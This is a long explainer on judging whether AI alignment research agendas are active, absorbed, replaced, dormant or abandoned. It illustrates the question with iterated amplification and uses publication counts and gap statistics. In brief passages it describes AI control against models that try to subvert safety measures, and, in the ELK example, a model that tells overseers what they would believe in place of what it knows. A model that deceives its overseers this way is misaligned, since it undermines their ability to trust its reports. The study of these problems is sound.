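# How to tell an abandoned AI alignment agenda from a dormant one

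## Alignment agendas and the states they can be in

An alignment agenda is a line of research on making advanced AI systems do what people intend. It usually spans several papers, and sometimes several organisations, linked by a shared method, aim or group of people. New agendas replace old ones quickly. When the papers on an agenda stop, it is hard to tell from outside whether its researchers have given it up, set it aside until something changes, carried its methods into other work, or continued without publishing.

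A newcomer to the field followed a link from a beginner's guide and began reading a series of posts by the researcher Paul Christiano on iterated amplification, a scheme for training AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check. Many of the posts dated from 2018, and one from March 2021 seemed to move on to something else, so the newcomer asked in the comments, "Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?" Christiano answered that he still thought the algorithm plausible, though by then he was working on other methods.

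Readers could not tell from the series itself whether the agenda was abandoned or dormant. *Iterated Amplification* (Christiano, 2018) introduced it as "one current approach to alignment", and the series' front page still had the same words seven years later. The forum's list of posts under the heading *iterated amplification* includes at least six by Christiano from November 2018 alone, so a later reader finds a burst of work with no indication of what came of it.

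In the 2023 *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, Gavin tried to list every agenda still being pursued. He wrote that the field has no common knowledge of what everyone is doing, "what is abandoned and why", or which projects have only changed their names. He said the live agendas had changed completely in the five years since he arrived, and he worried that nobody can allocate resources well without knowing where they go now.

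A student who mistakes an abandoned agenda for a live one may spend a year rediscovering the flaw that ended it, if nobody wrote the flaw down. Someone who assumes a dormant agenda was refuted will overlook work that perhaps needed only another researcher, or better models than existed at the time. The difference also matters to funders, because a grant can restart an agenda that stopped for lack of money, provided somebody still wants to do the work, but can't do much for one whose author now thinks the central idea is wrong.

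### Amplification, its relatives, and impact measures

Amplification shares a starting point with factored cognition, debate and eliciting latent knowledge. Developers train models partly by having people judge the output, and at some level of difficulty people can no longer judge it. Impact measures, which also appear on lists of stopped agendas, have a separate origin.

Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), or amplification for short, alternates between two steps, starting with a weak but trustworthy model, A₀. In the amplification step, a person splits a hard question into parts, has copies of A₀ answer them, and assembles the answers. The person and the copies together can do more than A₀ could alone, but they are slow. In the distillation step, developers train a new model, A₁, to give the same answers directly. The person then gets copies of A₁ and the process repeats, so that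 Aₙ₊₁ = Distil(Amplify(Aₙ)). For the result to be safe, both steps have to preserve whatever made A₀ trustworthy, and the person with copies has to stay capable enough to teach the next model.

The amplification step relies on factored cognition, the hypothesis that people can solve a hard task by splitting it into small parts, each done by someone who sees little of the whole. For example, a group might have to answer a question about the plot of a long novel when no participant may read more than a page. Somebody has to decide which pages matter, break the question into smaller ones that make sense on their own, and combine the replies. Whether this works is largely a question about reasoning, and volunteers can test it without any AI. Ought, a non-profit, made it a research programme before its staff turned to Elicit, an AI research assistant.

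In debate, developers train two models to argue opposing sides of a question before a judge who knows less than either. Each side attacks the weakest step in the other's case, so the judge has to check only the disputed step. Developers hope that true claims are easier to defend than false ones. Debate does not strictly fit the amplify-and-distil pattern, but Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, who worked on debate, thought the two approaches were nearly equivalent and that probably either both would work or neither would. Both rely on factored cognition, which breaks an argument too large for one person into a tree of pieces that a person can check.

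Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when its overseers cannot check the answer. Suppose a model runs the security of a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. A thief swaps the diamond for a convincing picture, so the cameras still show a diamond, but the model may well have worked out that the real one is gone. Rewarding answers that look right to the overseer could produce a model that reports what it knows, or one that reports what the overseer would believe. Both models give the same answers to every question the overseer can check properly, so they get the same training score. Christiano arrived at this problem by looking for the hardest cases for amplification and the methods that followed it.

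Impact measures are meant to limit the side effects an AI agent causes while pursuing its goal. A robot whose task is to carry a box across a room may knock over a vase because its objective doesn't mention vases. The proposed remedy is to penalise the agent for changing its surroundings more than the task requires. In the simplest form, the agent maximises R − λI, where R is the reward for the task, I measures how far the agent's actions have moved the world from some baseline (such as what would have happened had it done nothing), and λ sets how heavily each unit of change is penalised. The designer then doesn't have to list everything the agent should leave alone, but it is hard to choose I and the baseline so that the penalty deters damage without also preventing the agent from doing its task. Impact measures don't depend on how well people can judge a model's answers, so what happens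 to this agenda is little evidence of what will happen to the other four.

### What exactly has stopped?

Whether amplification is dead depends on what the word refers to. It might mean a problem, a method, a team or a name, and these have fared differently.

The compilers of the Shallow Reviews, the yearly surveys that Gavin's list began, ran into this too. *Methodology*, which explains how the 2025 edition came about, treats an agenda as an abstraction over papers and organisations "in a messy many-to-many relation". Similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators" can each make something an agenda. The compilers put Anthropic's work on circuits, which is tightly coherent, at one end of the range, and "iterative alignment", the routine nudging of models by adjusting their outputs, at the other. Iterative alignment is enormous and has no leader, so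 it is hard to see how anyone could be in a position to abandon it.

Amplification is plainly active if it is defined by the problem it addresses, which is supervising models whose work people cannot check. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists an "amplified oversight" team at Google DeepMind and several debate papers, including a new protocol by Jonah Brown-Cohen and Irving and a sketch of how debate could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use. Agendas defined this broadly almost never die out. When Gavin wrote that the field had turned over completely, he made an exception in a footnote for anyone who zooms out as far as "vague stuff like 'ontology identification'", the question of how an AI system represents the world.

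Amplification looks absorbed if it is taken as a method, the loop of amplifying and distilling. Gavin put it in an appendix titled "Graveyard", but with an arrow to "Critiques and recursive reward modelling". Critiques are faults that a model finds in another model's output, to help a person judge it. Recursive reward modelling trains helper models to assist people in judging the results of a more capable one. The evidence is thin, because it is one line in a list and doesn't show which parts of the loop survive. Christiano has said that recursive reward modelling fits the general pattern of iterated amplification but that, as he understood it, its inventors reached it mostly on their own. If that's right, the two methods are similar but one didn't grow out of the other to any great extent, and "absorbed" overstates the connection.

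For the team, the provisional answer is that the agenda was replaced, since Christiano and his collaborators went on to other ways of attacking the same problem. In his reply to the newcomer, he called these "training strategies" within a single continuing programme and would not call any of them "paradigms". On that view, little had stopped.

An agenda can continue after its flagship team, the group most identified with it, has ended. Tracking teams can therefore mislead, although they are easy to see. In 2023 Gavin noted that recursive reward modelling was "supposedly not dead", since OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to build it as one of its tools. By late 2025 Arb Research had found no named successor to that team at OpenAI, but people elsewhere may still use the method.

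As a name, "iterated amplification" is the closest of the four to abandoned. Part of the phrase survives in the title of DeepMind's team, but the full phrase appears mostly in posts that are now years old. Even this verdict is uncertain, because a name can stay in use after it has reportedly been replaced. Gavin wrote in 2023 that debate was "now called" other things, yet papers with "debate" in the title kept appearing. Because people search by name, most of them judge an agenda by that unit without having chosen to, and it is the one that makes the agenda look most abandoned.

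Whether to assess an agenda's method, team or problem depends on the purpose. Somebody deciding what to learn probably cares about the method. A funder choosing whom to support cares about the team, and somebody wondering whether a research question is still open cares about the problem. "Amplification is dead" is too vague to be true or false until the writer specifies which of the three they mean.

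### Five states and how to sort a case

With the unit fixed, an agenda can be in one of five states:

- Active: someone is now working on it, in public or not.
- Absorbed: people still use its methods, inside other work or under another name.
- Replaced: the same people, or their successors, pursue the same problem with a different method.
- Dormant: nobody is working on it now, but someone able to resume it still thinks it worth resuming, at once or under a stated condition.
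- Abandoned: those who worked on it have stopped and do not mean to resume, and nobody else has taken it up.

The following questions, in this order, sort a case into one of them:

1. Is anyone working on it now? If yes, it is active.
2. If not, do people still use its methods elsewhere? If yes, it is absorbed.
3. If not, have the same people or their successors gone at the same problem another way? If yes, it is replaced.
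4. If not, does someone able to resume it still think that worth doing? If yes, it is dormant.
5. If not, do those who did the work mean to stay away from it? If yes, it is abandoned.

The answer at any of these steps may be unknown, which is different from no. If an agenda has no recent papers and no word from its authors, an outsider can't tell which state it is in, so "silent" is a better entry than a guess.

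The order of the questions matters because more than one answer can be yes. Christiano moved to other methods but still thought the old one plausible, so at the level of his team amplification is replaced and arguably also dormant. Asking about replacement first records where the effort went, which most people will want to know, and a note can add that someone still thinks the old method plausible. The second question also requires judgement. Later work borrows something from nearly every method, so if any borrowed idea counted, no method would ever be abandoned. A reasonable minimum is that someone could point to the part of the later work that does what the old method did.

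The first three questions are about what people are doing, and a patient outsider can often answer them from papers, code and job changes. The last two are about what people intend and what they would do if circumstances changed, and this is the main difficulty in telling a dormant agenda from an abandoned one. For example, two researchers might each have published four papers on an idea between 2018 and 2020 and nothing on it since. One thinks the idea needs more capable models than existed then and means to go back to it. The other found a flaw that she considers fatal and told only a few colleagues. Their records of papers, grants and code would look the same, however carefully someone compiled them.

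Researchers can also work actively on an agenda for a year without publishing. Gavin listed ELK's public output for 2023 as "Nothing public", yet Christiano and his colleague Mark Xu were working on it, trying to develop a framework of "formal heuristic arguments" for reasoning about neural networks. A year without papers is therefore compatible with three of the five states, and classifying a "silent" agenda as one of them requires evidence from outside the publication list.

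Evidence that an agenda is dormant rather than abandoned comes mostly from what researchers say and then do. A remark like "I might come back to this" is weak evidence because it is easy to make. A stated condition is better because others can check whether it has been met. Suppose a researcher says that an idea must wait for models that can follow long instructions. If the researcher is still doing something else two years after such models arrive, the case for "dormant" is much weaker. The response to a direct offer is better evidence still. If someone is offered a salary to resume the work and declines, that is more informative than any interview.

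Calling an agenda abandoned takes more evidence than calling it dormant. One person willing and able to resume the work is enough to make an agenda dormant. To call it abandoned, you need to know the intentions of everyone who did the work and also that nobody else has picked it up, including people you have never heard of. Nobody can check all of that, so a verdict of "abandoned" is always somewhat provisional, even when the person who proposed the agenda has disowned it. An admirer who lacks the skills to resume the work, or access to the models it needs, does not make the agenda dormant.

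### Where two existing systems draw the line

The 2023 Shallow Review's rule for inclusion was, loosely, that Gavin had heard of the agenda and at least one person had recently been working on it. Agendas that failed this test could go into the Graveyard. There he drew an arrow from amplification to its supposed successors and listed supposed new names for debate. He thought that work on impact measures had turned into "power aversion", which means training models to avoid gaining more power than they need. He gave "ambitious value learning" only a question mark. In the terms above, many of these entries are absorbed agendas, or guesses at absorbed ones, and relatively few are plainly abandoned.

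By 2025 the compilers had split the category into two closing lists. One holds agendas and organisations "without public outputs this year" (30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025), and the other is "Graveyard (known to be inactive)". The compilers checked with people involved in most of the agendas they moved to either list, in case they had missed something.

Drug companies also start many more projects than they finish, and editors of commercial databases have had to decide for decades when a project with no news counts as over. AdisInsight's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2015) describes one system, in which editors watch journals, press releases, company websites and trial registries, and label inactive development "no development reported", "suspended" or "discontinued".

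| Label | What it requires | Nearest state |
|---|---|---|
| Without public outputs this year (*Methodology*) | A year with no public technical output that the compilers know of, though the people are "active otherwise" | Active, or unknown |
| Graveyard (known to be inactive) (*Methodology*) | Knowledge that work has stopped, in most cases after asking | Dormant or abandoned |
| No development reported (AdisInsight) | Silence of about 2 years in clinical development, or 3–4 years for a research programme | Unknown |
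| Suspended (AdisInsight) | The company reports a suspension | Dormant |
| Discontinued (AdisInsight) | Confirmation that development has stopped, for the whole drug or for one disease | Usually abandoned |

Both systems record silence separately from a known stop, and neither treats silence alone as the end of the work. AdisInsight's editors say that work may be continuing on a programme marked "no development reported", and they may leave a programme marked active during a long trial even if nothing new has come out. They also allow more time for research programmes, which seems sensible, though AdisInsight gives no reason for it. Laboratory work produces fewer public events than a clinical trial does, so a gap is weaker evidence that work has stopped. By the same reasoning, a theoretical agenda like ELK should get more time than one that runs experiments on current models every few months.

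The Shallow Reviews have no counterpart to "suspended". Their Graveyard lists agendas on which work has stopped, whether or not anyone would resume it, so it does not separate dormant agendas from abandoned ones, the distinction that matters most to a newcomer or funder. Drug databases can record a declared pause, but they classify it differently. AdisInsight counts suspended drugs as inactive, while Pharmaprojects, a rival database run by the firm Citeline, includes them in its total of drugs in development. *Pharma R&D Annual Review 2026* (Lloyd, 2026) shows 136 suspended drugs in that total. A contest to predict which drugs would win approval did not use the distinction at all. According to a reply in a forum thread titled *whats the meaning of outcome*, suspended, discontinued and "no development reported" all counted as failures, coded 0, so a model trained on those labels would treat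 a pause and a rejection as the same outcome.

The time limits vary even more than the labels. Pharmaprojects reviews a record after more than a year without an update, though the review may well leave the drug's status unchanged. AdisInsight waits two years, or three to four. *The insufficient publication of early-phase clinical trials in oncology*, a study of cancer drugs, started with drugs that another database listed as discontinued, but still required confirmation from a company report, a statement in a trial publication, or at least ten years without a new report. The right limit depends on how the information will be used. A subscriber who wants to know what competitors are doing this year can tolerate some false alarms, but they would undermine a study whose results depend on the drugs really being discontinued.

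Drug researchers also have to choose which unit to track, but they have the advantage of defining it before they count. AdisInsight can mark a drug as discontinued for one disease while it is still in development for another. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* uses a broader unit, the pair of a biological target and a disease. A pair is "active" if at least one drug for it is still in development, and "historical" only when work on all of them has ceased. The difference between a drug and a pair is very close to the difference between a method and a problem in alignment, since a drug or a training scheme can fail while the idea it was meant to test is still being pursued.

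The Shallow Reviews have changed how they group work into agendas between editions. According to *Methodology*, the 2025 agendas are "less charisma-based and more about solution type" than those of 2024, and the compilers split some and merged others while they worked. An agenda listed under its leader's name in one edition may be missing from the next because the compilers filed its papers under a technique, even if nobody has stopped working on it.

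Drug databases show how large that kind of artefact can get. Citeline's count of drugs in development fell by 3.9%, from 23,875 in January 2025 to 22,940 a year later, the first drop since the mid-1990s. Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* (2026) led with the fall, but noted that a change in data collection might have affected it. Lloyd explains that Citeline rebuilt its editorial systems in 2024 and paused its yearly review of stale records, which probably inflated the 2025 figure. Staff then worked through the backlog and moved an abnormally large number of drugs to "no development reported" at once. Most of these were preclinical, meaning not yet in human trials. The count of active preclinical drugs fell by 14%, from 12,704 to 10,929, while the number in human trials rose. Lloyd thinks the true total has been fairly flat. Much of the apparent wave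 of discontinued drugs came from staff clearing the backlog. A list of alignment agendas is at least as exposed to this problem when a few people compile it once a year, spending about two hours on each entry by Arb Research's account.

A confirmed stop is not always final. *Computational integration and meta-analysis of abandoned cardio-(vascular/renal/metabolic) therapeutics discontinued during clinical trials* notes that another company sometimes acquires a discontinued drug, and that some drugs go back into preclinical studies for the same disease. Others have stayed discontinued for more than ten years. The paper reports that reasons for discontinuation could be found for only a small number of drugs, and warns that searching under a different synonym can return different results. Searches for work on amplification have the same synonym problem, because it goes by various names.

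Drug companies update the status of their drugs in quarterly filings, and trial registries keep a public record of the studies. Alignment researchers don't file anything when they stop working on an agenda, so anyone who wants to know whether it has been discontinued usually has to write to them.

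## Counting publications and testing a silence

Before writing to an agenda's researchers, it is worth checking that they have stopped publishing on it. People often conclude that they have after one search under one name, or because the agenda is missing from a yearly list, and either can be misleading. A careful count takes longer, but it also provides the dates needed to calculate how surprising the silence is.

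### Building the count

The first step in counting publications is to list every name the agenda has had, its abbreviations, and the broader terms that later authors file it under. For amplification, these include "iterated amplification", "iterated distillation and amplification", "IDA", "supervised IDA", which appears in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), and "imitative amplification", from *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) uses "iterated amplification and distillation", which an exact search for the usual word order would miss. Searching titles for any of these names would also miss *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), in which Christiano and his colleagues proposed and tested the method.

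Small agendas can change their names before outsiders have any way of knowing. In the comments on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (technicalities, Stag and colleagues, 2024), a researcher listed as "Altair agent foundations" explained that the work was now called "Dovetail research", a name nobody had yet made public.

Broader terms help find papers that don't use the old name. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) puts iterated amplification under "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems when people can't directly evaluate the outputs. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) does the same, and links it to factored cognition and recursive summarisation (summarising a long text by first summarising its parts) as a form of task decomposition. Papers found with these terms are only candidates, because most papers on scalable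 oversight have little to do with amplification, and counting them all would make the agenda look active even after work on it had stopped.

The next step is to choose the sources. An alignment agenda usually needs at least three: arXiv, the server where machine learning researchers post papers; the forums where they post essays and early results; and the laboratories' own blogs. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) give a good example of a documented count in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They read through the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They also used a program to collect arXiv papers with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies, then checked the results by hand.

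They included papers that had a strong association with one of the three companies, dated from between January 2022 and July 2024, and were relevant to safe AI development. A strong association meant that the company had published the work on its website or that the first author gave the company as an affiliation. They judged relevance from the title and abstract, and read further when unsure. This left 80 papers, which they put in a public spreadsheet. The 2024 Shallow Review was far looser, stating that "the inclusion criterion is vibes". That is reasonable for a newcomers' guide, but nobody can apply the same rule a year later and compare the results.

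Fixed rules still leave awkward decisions. Delaney and colleagues counted only DeepMind's papers until Google merged it with Google Brain, another of its AI groups, in April 2023, and counted the combined group's papers after that, so some of any later rise would come from the merger. When tracking an agenda, the hardest decision is usually whether a paper has to develop or use the method, or only has to name it. It is best to decide this before looking at the dates, because afterwards it is tempting to pick the rule that confirms an existing suspicion.

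Each item's date should be that of its first public version. Authors revise arXiv papers, sometimes long after finishing the work, and a corrected table shouldn't make an old project look current. Even the first version appears later than the work itself, by however long the authors took to write it up.

The next step is to group the items that came from one project and count the project once, at its earliest date, because the same work can produce a paper, a blog post and a code release. In the 2025 review by Arb Research, MONA, a training method from Google DeepMind, appears in three sections under two titles. The review's list of 57 outputs on red-teaming, which means attacking models to find their faults, includes the study *Agentic Misalignment* twice and the auditing tool Petri twice. Some of this repetition is intentional, since the compilers let work appear in several places, but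 a tally of the entries would still count some projects more than once.

The final step is to report the number of projects for each year and their share of the field, along with the names, sources and rules used to produce these figures. The count will still omit unpublished work, and more work goes unpublished in some subjects than in others. Delaney and colleagues suggest that companies can publish research on the inner workings of models fairly freely, but have reason to keep some work on resisting attacks private, because attackers could learn from it. A year without papers is therefore weaker evidence that work has stopped on resisting attacks than on the inner workings of models. A count can also miss published work by mistake. Faulty code led Delaney and colleagues to exclude some relevant papers, and they issued a corrected version in September 2024.

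### Counts and shares

An agenda's share of publications depends on the size of the whole field, and estimates of that size depend on how thoroughly someone searched. Arb Research gives about 200 links for the 2023 Shallow Review, 300 for 2024 and 800 for 2025, a fourfold increase in two years. It also estimates that the field grew around 20% a year. At that rate, growth alone would have multiplied the total by 1.2², or 1.44, leaving a factor of about 2.8 unexplained. For growth to account for the whole increase, the field would have had to double every year.

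Arb Research's explanation is "We looked harder and the field has grown", and the record supports the first part. Technicalities and colleagues spent about an hour on each entry in 2024, compared with about two hours in 2025. The 2024 team scraped every post on the Alignment Forum, the field's main research forum, but reviewed only the top 100. According to *Methodology*, the 2025 team took in every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, all the papers of about 120 researchers, and all the posts on that forum. They also added sections, so some of the increase came from wider scope. The 20% figure is rough and given without a derivation, but it would have to be very wrong to remove the discrepancy.

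Suppose that an agenda produced exactly five papers in each of these years, and that each review included all five.

| Year | Links in the review | Share for five papers | Links if only the field had grown | Share for five papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 200 | 2.5% | 200 | 2.5% |
| 2024 | 300 | 1.7% | 240 | 2.1% |
| 2025 | 800 | 0.6% | 288 | 1.7% |

Going by the published totals, the agenda seems to have lost three quarters of its share. Growth in the field alone would have reduced that share by less than a third. The rest of the apparent drop comes from the compilers finding and including more work from outside the agenda. The people working on the agenda were as productive in 2025 as in 2023, and at five papers a year it is still active, whatever its share of the total.

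Raw counts can also make a shrinking agenda look like it is growing. This would happen if an agenda's output fell from ten papers to five, but a search found only three of the ten and later all five. Running one search over all the years at once, with the same terms and rules for the agenda and for the field, avoids both problems. Comparing successive editions of somebody else's list doesn't, because the compilers change their methods from year to year.

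When an agenda's paper count is stable but its share of the field's papers is falling, newcomers are usually choosing other topics. A student may use this to guess where the jobs will be, but it isn't evidence that anyone has stopped working on the agenda.

### Mistakes in the lists

Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain produces social instincts and what that implies for AI, was in the 2023 review under "Social-instinct AGI". The 2024 edition initially left him out. He commented that he was still working and had just posted a summary of his year, and a section was added for him. The 2025 edition includes two of his pieces under reinforcement learning safety. Someone using an uncorrected copy of the 2024 list could have recorded that the agenda stopped and then revived, although Byrnes had worked on it throughout.

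Byrnes read the review and pointed out the error in a comment. Researchers who publish elsewhere are less likely to notice they are missing, so the corrected list is probably most reliable for people who use the forum. The 2025 compilers used language models to help filter more than 3,000 candidate links, found that the models systematically missed things, and went through the links again by hand. They warn that leaving out a paper or researcher "is not strong negative evidence about their relevance".

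Lists can also include titles and papers that do not exist. After the 2025 review came out, a commenter from AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, reported that all three titles in its entry seemed to be invented, although the links led to real work. The entry also cited a critique that the commenter could not find, with a web address that looked like an unfilled template. The commenter suspected that a language model was responsible. The compilers told another reader that they had written the review themselves and had documented their use of such models, and the entry now has the three real titles. The links were right, so the number of outputs was right too, but anyone who searched for the titles would have found nothing and might have concluded that the work had disappeared. It is safer to open each link and copy the title and date from the page.

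### The gap test

Biologists face a similar problem when nobody has seen a species for years. They can't observe the death of its last member, so they judge from the dates of past sightings. Smith and Solow (2011), in *Missing and presumed lost*, describe an older rule that declared a species extinct after 50 years without a sighting. But a 50-year gap is much stronger evidence of extinction for an animal that people used to see every summer than for one they saw twice in a century, so the same limit doesn't suit both. Palaeobiologists first used sighting records to estimate when a species died out, and according to *Inferring Extinction Year using a Bayesian Approach*, Andrew Solow brought the idea into conservation biology in 1993.

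The simplest version carries over to research papers. Suppose an agenda produced n outputs during a period of length T, the last of them at time t. Assume that outputs arrive independently and at a steady average rate for the whole period. Each is then equally likely to fall anywhere in it, so the chance that any one output falls in the first t years is t/T. The chance that all n do is

p = (t/T)ⁿ.

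This is the probability that an agenda with steady output would have its last output this early by chance. If the period is measured from the first output, n excludes that output, because it falls at the start by definition and gives no information about the gap.

An agenda might be watched for eight years and produce its last output at the end of the third. If it had six outputs, p = (3/8)⁶, or about 0.003. A steady agenda would show such a long silence about once in 360 cases, so it is reasonable to conclude that the rate fell. If it had two outputs, p = (3/8)², or about 0.14, which is one case in seven, so the same five-year silence is very weak evidence that the rate fell.

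Smith and Solow apply the formula to the Caribbean monk seal, with recorded sightings in 1915, 1922, 1932, 1948 and 1952. They measure the period from the first sighting to 2011, which leaves four later sightings and gives (37/96)⁴ = 0.022. They conclude that it is safe to call the seal extinct by the usual standard of 0.05.

The steady rate is a strong assumption, and alignment research has been growing. If the expected output rises by 20% a year, more of it should fall late in the period, and an early end becomes more surprising. The fraction t/T is then replaced by the share of expected output that falls before t:

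(1.2ᵗ − 1)/(1.2ᵀ − 1).

For t = 3 and T = 8 this comes to 0.728/3.300, or 0.22. With two outputs, p drops from 0.14 to about 0.05. The calculation now assumes that a healthy agenda would have grown as fast as the field. That may be fair for a topic that attracts students and new laboratories, but it is a poor assumption for two theorists working alone, who would get a small p just by carrying on at their old pace.

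The rate can also fall gradually. Smith and Solow give a second test, for a rate that was already declining exponentially before the end:

p = F(t)/F(T), with F(x) = 1 − Σ (−1)ⁱ⁻¹ C(n, i) (1 − ix/s)ⁿ⁻¹.

Here s is the sum of all n dates, measured from the start of the period, C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n, and the sum runs from i = 1 to the whole part of s/x. The formula uses the sum of the dates because it reflects how early the outputs came as a group, and so how steep the decline may have been. For the monk seal, p rises from 0.022 to 0.17 and is no longer significant, though Smith and Solow see no sign of a decline in the sightings before 1952. The effect on research agendas can be just as large. If the six outputs in the example came at six-month intervals over three years, p rises from 0.003 to about 0.10.

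The gap test's greatest weakness for alignment agendas is that research often tapers off as people finish one project while starting another, and half a dozen dates are rarely enough to distinguish a taper from a sudden stop. The steady-rate value is best read as showing that output fell at some point, and the declining-rate value as a check on whether output probably reached zero.

Search effort also matters. Smith and Solow treat the sighting rate as roughly proportional to the number of animals multiplied by the effort put into seeing them. For papers, the rate depends on how much work people do, how much of it they publish and how much of that a search finds. A laboratory that stops publishing, or a search that omits its blog, produces the same gap as a team that quits. Even an intensive search can miss a surviving species. *Inferring Extinction Year using a Bayesian Approach* describes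 a snail in the Seychelles that nobody saw from 1997 until 2014, despite exhaustive surveys in 2005 and 2006.

It is easy to misread p as the probability that the agenda is still going. That probability also depends on how likely it seemed before anyone looked at the gap. Solow's 1993 work included a Bayesian version, which multiplies the prior odds that the agenda is still going by

(n − 1)/((T/t)ⁿ⁻¹ − 1),

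assuming a steady rate and no reason to think one stopping date likelier than another. Starting from even odds, the agenda with six outputs has about a 4% chance of still being active after its five silent years. For the one with two outputs the chance is 38%, so writing it off would be a mistake more than a third of the time.

Running the test on many agendas also produces false positives. The 2025 review covers about 70, and even if nobody had stopped working on any of them, chance alone would put three or four below 0.05. A small value is more convincing when someone had a reason to test that agenda in particular.

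Even a reliable small value shows only that the publication rate fell, not why it fell or how long the silence will last.

### Running the test on amplification

A few arXiv searches for the method's names found twelve papers, dated October 2018 to October 2026. A full count would include forums and blogs and would surely find more, so the figures below illustrate the test but do not settle the case.

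Three of the twelve develop the method. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (October 2018), Christiano and his colleagues compared amplification with ordinary training on the correct answers. Their system learned the tasks almost as fast but used about twice the computation per question. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (June 2019) formally models the version that uses supervised learning. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (December 2020) formally defines the amplification step and combines the method with various safeguards.

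Most of the later papers only mention amplification. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) is about Sparrow, a chatbot, and mentions amplification in a sample conversation where a user asks about approaches to AI safety. *AI Alignment* (2023) is a survey with a section on the method. Delaney and colleagues give it a paragraph in 2024 and call it too early in its development to help with current systems, which makes it sound like work in progress.

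Five of the twelve papers are from 2026, and none of them develops the method. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cite it as related work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* include it in lists of proposals. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* has an entry for "debate and amplification", but the entry describes only debate, in which two models argue before a human judge.

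The last paper, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (March 2025), is the hardest to classify. It discusses the amplify-and-distil loop at length, using as its example AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that went through an estimated 1,960 rounds of the loop, and suggests that developers might train language models the same way. But the amplification there comes from giving the model more computation for each answer, and the purpose is to make the model more capable, with no need for human supervision. The paper therefore counts as work on the loop but probably not as work on the alignment agenda.

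The next table starts the clock at the first paper, in October 2018, and stops it eight years later.

| What counts | Papers | Last one | p, steady rate | p, 20% yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any paper that names the method | 12 | October 2026 | No gap to test | No gap to test |
| Papers that develop it | 3 | December 2020 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| The same, plus *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* | 4 | March 2025 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
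| Experiments on it | 1 | October 2018 | Cannot be calculated | Cannot be calculated |

The result depends on which papers are counted. If every paper that mentions amplification counts, the agenda looks more active than ever, because authors keep citing the 2018 paper. If only papers that develop amplification count, the gap in publications is suggestive assuming a steady publication rate, and significant assuming the agenda should have grown with the field. Counting one more paper removes the effect. The strictest rule leaves a single paper, which marks the start of the period being tested, so there is no data left for a test.

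How outputs are grouped matters as much. Counting six of Christiano's forum posts from November 2018 as separate outputs alongside the three papers would lower the steady-rate value from 0.07 to about 0.00003. But the test assumes that outputs arrive independently, and six posts by one author in one month plainly didn't.

The 0.07 is probably too low, because these searches used the agenda's own names. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* describes a 2026 experiment on "subtask delegation", in which splitting up a task helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The separate pieces still showed what a conversation was about, but not whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. The experiment tests the idea that amplification depends on, yet a search for "amplification" would easily miss it.

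## Following the researchers: Christiano from amplification to eliciting latent knowledge

Researchers sometimes rename their methods, so following the people behind an agenda can turn up work that a search for its name would miss. It can also help explain a gap in publications. Someone may have stopped because they found a flaw, had a better idea, or took a new job that left no time for research.

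### How to track an agenda's authors

1. List the authors of the agenda's core papers, using the same rule as in the publication count, so that papers which only mention the method don't add names.
2. Record what each author works on now, with a date and a source.
3. Find the last time each author cited the agenda, and the last time each defended it.
4. Look for newcomers, meaning people who publish on the agenda without any of the original authors.

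The dates matter because online profiles go out of date. *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, a profile from the US standards agency NIST, still lists him as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. He is now a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the OpenAI Foundation described as the institute's successor when he joined the foundation's board.

Defending a method, by saying it could still work or by answering an objection, is much better evidence that an author might go back to it than citing it is. Authors go on citing methods they would no longer use, often just to record where an idea came from.

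Looking for newcomers takes the most work, because there is no list of names to start from. But without that step, the procedure only shows what happened to the flagship team.

The three papers that develop amplification have eight authors between them. Christiano wrote the 2018 paper with Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei. Amodei now runs Anthropic, and in late 2025 Arb Research listed Shlegeris under AI control, which aims to get useful work out of models safely even if they try to subvert the safety measures. Tom Everitt and Victoria Krakovna, who wrote the 2019 paper on causal influence diagrams with two others, were at Google DeepMind. Evan Hubinger, who wrote the overview of 11 proposals, led Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team. Most of the eight stayed in AI safety, so the end of the amplification papers doesn't mean they lost interest in the field. Christiano's path is the most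 informative because he proposed the method and gave reasons for moving on.

### What he worked on, and why he moved

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. In August 2019, less than a year after the amplification paper, he gave the interview published as AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*. He was relatively optimistic about amplification, and thought that even if it wasn't the answer, it would probably share subproblems with whatever turned out to matter. He also cared a lot about making aligned systems competitive with unaligned ones, which helps explain why he later took limits on amplification's capabilities so seriously. Those limits don't make amplification dangerous, but if a carefully supervised model is much less capable than an unsupervised one, developers have a reason to use the unsupervised one.

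He described two such limits when he answered the newcomer's question in *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that’s being pursued?*. He had written about one of them in the 2020 post *Inaccessible Information*. Information is inaccessible when a model has it but nobody can check the model's answers well enough to train it to report that information. Suppose developers train a model to predict patients' test results, and can compare every prediction with the real result. To predict well, the model may have inferred, in effect, which patients have a disease that no doctor has yet described. But the developers have nothing to compare that with, so they can't train the model to report it.

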